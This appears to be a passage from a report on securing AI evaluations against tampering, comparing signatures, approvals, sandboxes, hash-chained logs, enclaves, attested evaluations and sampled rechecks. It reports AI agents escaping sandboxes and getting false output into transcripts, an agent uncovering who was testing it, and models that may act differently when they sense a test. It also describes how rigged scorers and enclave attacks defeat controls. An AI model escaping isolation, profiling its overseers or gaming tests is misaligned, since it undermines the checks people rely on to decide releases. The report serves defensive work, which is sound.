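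Signatures also protect only what they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged software but leave out templates and settings, which people often edit later. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have blocked the attack in that study. In the two Grok incidents, a signature on the weights would have stayed valid because only the system prompt changed.

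Checking a model's signature can be fast. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads to the server that will run it added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The paper's system hashes models up to 269 times faster by using the GPU, the chip that runs the model.

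Enforcement of signature checks is further behind than their speed. According to Kliukovkin, operators still have to set up these checks by hand when they load a model onto a server. He has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used platform for running models. The design was still under review by the project in July 2026. The proposed system would check the files only once, at the start, so it would miss later changes. It also assumes that nobody has altered the settings that specify which hash or signer to accept.

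Signing helps least against insiders. Gan and Ghodsi cite the ByteDance case as an attack that the lack of authentication made possible. But ByteDance alleges that the intern changed the project's code while he had valid access, and someone with that access might also have been able to sign the altered code.

### Two-person approval and separate duties

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each deployment and changes to training data and the software that filters it. For deployments, they also want a log of who approved the model, what testing it had and how it should behave. These proposals have no trial results. The 2021 version of SLSA also included two-person review, but only at the highest of its four levels.

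Requiring a second approver makes sabotage harder for someone acting alone and lets the approver refuse a change proposed by an overeager employee or AI agent. It does little against two people who share a motive, or an executive who can overrule both approvers. Software also has to enforce the two-approver rule. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but the company said someone circumvented it.

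The time spent on reviews depends on what needs approval. If a team changes its harness 40 times a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviews take ten hours a week, or a quarter of one engineer's time. That is manageable for scorers, release thresholds and system prompts, but nobody could approve every record that enters a results store. For the store, a company could let only the harness add records and require two people to approve any later edit. A compromised harness could still add false records.

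Separating duties means that the people who build a model don't score it, and that neither the builders nor the scorers can release it alone. This addresses the wish to make a product or a team look good, a motive that the sabotage studies mostly don't cover. The contractor that guarded Y-12 had this motive.

Giving builders and testers separate job titles achieves little if they all report to the executive who promised the launch date. Separating the staff also leaves a gap if both groups use the same AI coding agent and it can edit both codebases.

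### Isolated test machines

Isolation is the main protection against the model under test. It can also stop a malicious package from sending stolen keys to its maker, if the package runs inside the isolated environment. It does not protect against the staff who administer the machines.

Isolation has been tested harder in the real world than any other protection covered here, and it has performed poorly. OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation in July 2026, and Anthropic's models had outside access because somebody had left a connection open. These failures show that a developer can't assume its barriers work, but they don't show how often isolation fails, since well-isolated tests seldom make news.

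Isolation has to contain the model and also keep information from it. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it and one member of staff, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place. A model that learns this much about its testers may also realise that it is being tested and behave differently.

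AISI also has a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, and it has used frontier models to search its own platform for misconfigurations. In October 2026 it described recent security changes to its evaluations and "the work that remains".

Stricter isolation makes tests less realistic. Attackers can download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may seem less dangerous than it is. A developer can offer a store of approved software instead, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a store.

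### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log links its entries so that a later change shows. In the usual design, each new record *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

If somebody alters the 54th of 200 records in a hash-chained log, its hash changes and so do the 146 after it. Someone in full control of the log could recalculate all of these hashes, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of the final one. Two organisations can do this easily because the hash is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the results.

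Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping training data in write-once storage, where no one can overwrite a record. They give no measured costs or results from a working system. The same storage would suit test results.

Hash-chained logs preserve entries whether or not they are true. If a corrupted scorer marks six successes as failures before the log receives them, every hash will still be correct. A chained log would also have preserved the false output that OpenAI's agents got into their transcripts.

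A log also can't reveal a run that was never recorded. A developer could reduce this risk by logging a number for each run before it starts, so that a missing result is noticeable. Someone would then have to explain each missing result, and some would be due to ordinary crashes.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program inside an enclave, a protected area that the chip encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine. Neither the cloud company that owns the server nor its administrators can read or alter what happens inside. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded, a process called attestation, and a remote user can check that statement before trusting the results.

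An enclave protects a developer that rents servers against the supplier and many outsiders, but not against an insider who writes a rigged scorer, because the enclave will run that scorer exactly as written.

Several groups have measured how confidential computing affects GPU performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used one older H100 chip. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also used an H100 but kept swapping models in and out of its memory.

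| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Running a model on B200s, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Running a model on B200s with unmodified software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Running a model on one H100 | 15–17% |
| Swapping models on one H100 | 31–41% |

Wang and colleagues report that throughput on the H100 was 17.7% and 21.1% higher without confidential mode. Recalculated from those figures, turning the mode on reduced throughput by 15% and 17%. They also found that requests took 21–27% longer on average with it on. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also use the protected mode as their baseline, and report that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection.

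An evaluation team that compares many checkpoints keeps loading new models, so its overhead may be closer to the last row than the first, but none of these overheads would rule out protecting a release-critical test. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Their low figures also depend on careful tuning, so other users may do worse.

These studies measured speed. Asad and Grunseid assume the security holds, and Wang and colleagues left Secure Boot, a standard protection, switched off. The security depends on the hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes attestation for large models, assumes that the processor and GPU are trustworthy and does not consider physical attacks.

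Enclaves are vulnerable to physical attacks. In 2025, researchers disclosed two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets from an enclave through a device attached to the server's memory. An attacker may be able to use these secrets to make an unprotected machine pass attestation. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that they require access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre resists them better. Guards are less reassuring to an evaluator who distrusts the company that employs them.

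*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the technical design can't rule out a chip maker colluding with a spy agency to produce valid but false attestations. It also describes an earlier processor flaw that let attackers forge attestations with software alone. An evaluator could run the same test on chips from two makers, so that an attacker would have to defeat both to forge the result.

### Attested evaluations

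An attested evaluation uses an enclave to prove which test somebody ran on which model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The developer sends an encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
2. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
3. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
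4. When the model is in use, another enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the statement, and refuses to run it if not.

The fourth step is the most valuable for a release because it would expose a swapped checkpoint without anyone having to trust the developer's registry.

The prototype was expensive because its enclaves could use only ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for an unprotected GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is, according to its results, the ratio between an unprotected ordinary processor and a GPU. Speed was a bigger problem, since at the measured rates one enclave would take about 63 days to generate 10 million tokens, and the GPU about 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to have an overhead as small as five times, and the newer measurements suggest that it could be much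 lower.

Memory limits also meant testing a compressed copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave could prove that the lower score was genuine, but only for the weaker, compressed model.

Trials with companies' own models have begun. In 2024, Anthropic and AISI tried the approach with public material, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In August 2026, Google announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with unreleased prompts. They couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation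 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail.

The pilot shows that a large company's lawyers and security staff can accept such an arrangement, which was far from certain beforehand. But it mainly tested confidentiality, and it used one of Google's smaller models. It also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust Google, the model's owner, not to attack its own hardware. Nothing suggests that it did. Testing an AI agent this way would be harder because the agent's tools, its sandbox and the scorer would also need protection.

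The US government is also interested in evaluations that keep models and data private. NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* that CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on them.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation was correct, without revealing its inputs or requiring trust in a chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower, which for now makes them impractical for long tests of large models.

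### Checking results a second time

Independent re-running needs no special hardware. Suppose that somebody has altered 5% of a large set of results at random, and a checker picks 60 at random and verifies each one. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, so the chance of finding at least one altered result is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The method requires many checks when few items have been altered. Liu and Tsai show that to keep the same chance of success, the number of checks must grow in proportion to *N*/*m*, where *N* is the number of items and *m* is the number altered. In the invented example with six false records out of 200, checking 60 at random would find at least one about 89% of the time. Reaching 95% would require checking 78 records, or 39% of the total. With six false records among 10,000, it would also require checking about 39%, which is more than 3,900 records.

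Someone who wants a dangerous model to look safe has to record successes as failures, so the false records will all be among the 152 reported failures. Checking 60 of those raises the chance of detection from 89% to 95% with no extra work.

These figures do not apply in two situations, where the chance of detection is zero however large the sample. The first is when the recheck uses the same compromised scorer, which will repeat every false verdict. The second is when all the alterations are outside the part of the test that the checker samples from. For example, a checker who samples only the programming tasks will never find a false result among the biology tasks.

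It also matters what the checker repeats. Rescoring a saved transcript should give the same verdict each time if the scorer follows fixed rules, so a mismatch is strong evidence of a fault. But the transcript may itself be false. Running the model again avoids that problem and introduces another, because models don't give the same answer every time. If a model solves a certain task in 70% of attempts, two honest attempts will disagree

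2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

of the time. A mismatch on a single task then proves almost nothing. Rescoring is better for finding a few altered verdicts, and a fresh run is better for detecting large-scale fabrication.

### What the protections cost

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the measures they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes", and that this prevents companies from adopting them. Evaluation teams rewrite their tests constantly, often just before a release, so a control that adds a day to each rewrite will tempt managers to grant exceptions. Companies could avoid some of this delay by leaving experimental tests lightly guarded and applying the full controls only to the few results that decide a release.

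Some protections also reduce what evaluators can learn. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues releases only one overall score, which protects the questions and the model. But in Anthropic's exercise with planted saboteurs, most of the sabotage was visible in the individual transcripts and not in the averages. An outside evaluator who gets only a signed average has stronger proof that the result is genuine, but learns less from it. The evaluator should at least be able to read the transcripts inside the protected environment.

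Every protection that relies on keys gives power to whoever controls them. With Sigstore, that includes the companies that verify publishers' identities, and with enclaves it includes the chip makers. Inside a company, a release that needs three signatures stops if one signer is ill or refuses. A spare key prevents this but gives a thief another key to steal. Signing also gets harder as more parties take part, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that the complexity grows combinatorially when every organisation that modifies a model has to vouch for its own changes.

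### Whether outsiders should run the deciding tests

The first argument for using outside evaluators is that they normally have less to lose when a test delays a release. The developer loses money, and its staff may lose bonuses or status. Outsiders also keep their own records, so altering the developer's stored results leaves the evaluator's copy intact. Some know things that the developer doesn't. For example, AISI has argued that state-backed evaluators bring special expertise on national security risks.

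The separate records give less protection if both organisations use the same software. One malicious update to a shared harness could corrupt both sets of tests, just as two reviewers built on the same model can miss the same bad change.

The case against using outside evaluators is also strong. Someone reportedly used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that every evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another route to it. Outside test environments have also failed, at Anthropic's partner and at AISI. Outside evaluators often have less time with a model than its developer and know less about getting the best performance out of it, so they may underestimate what it can do. They may also depend on the developer's goodwill for their next contract or invitation.

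Which side is right depends largely on who is expected to tamper. Adding organisations probably weakens protection against thieves and foreign intelligence services, since each organisation has its own weak points. But an outsider protects against a developer's own managers better than any internal control, because managers can overrule all of those controls. Public evidence is not enough to determine which danger is greater. However, a developer can reduce the security risk by giving evaluators access through its own guarded systems, whereas it can't make itself independent of its own interests.

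This favours splitting the work between the developer and an outside evaluator. The developer would run the full set of tests, since it knows the model best, and the evaluator would recheck a sample with its own scorer and add some private tests. The developer should send the evaluator a hash of its complete results before the evaluator chooses which ones to check, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could make sure that those records were correct.
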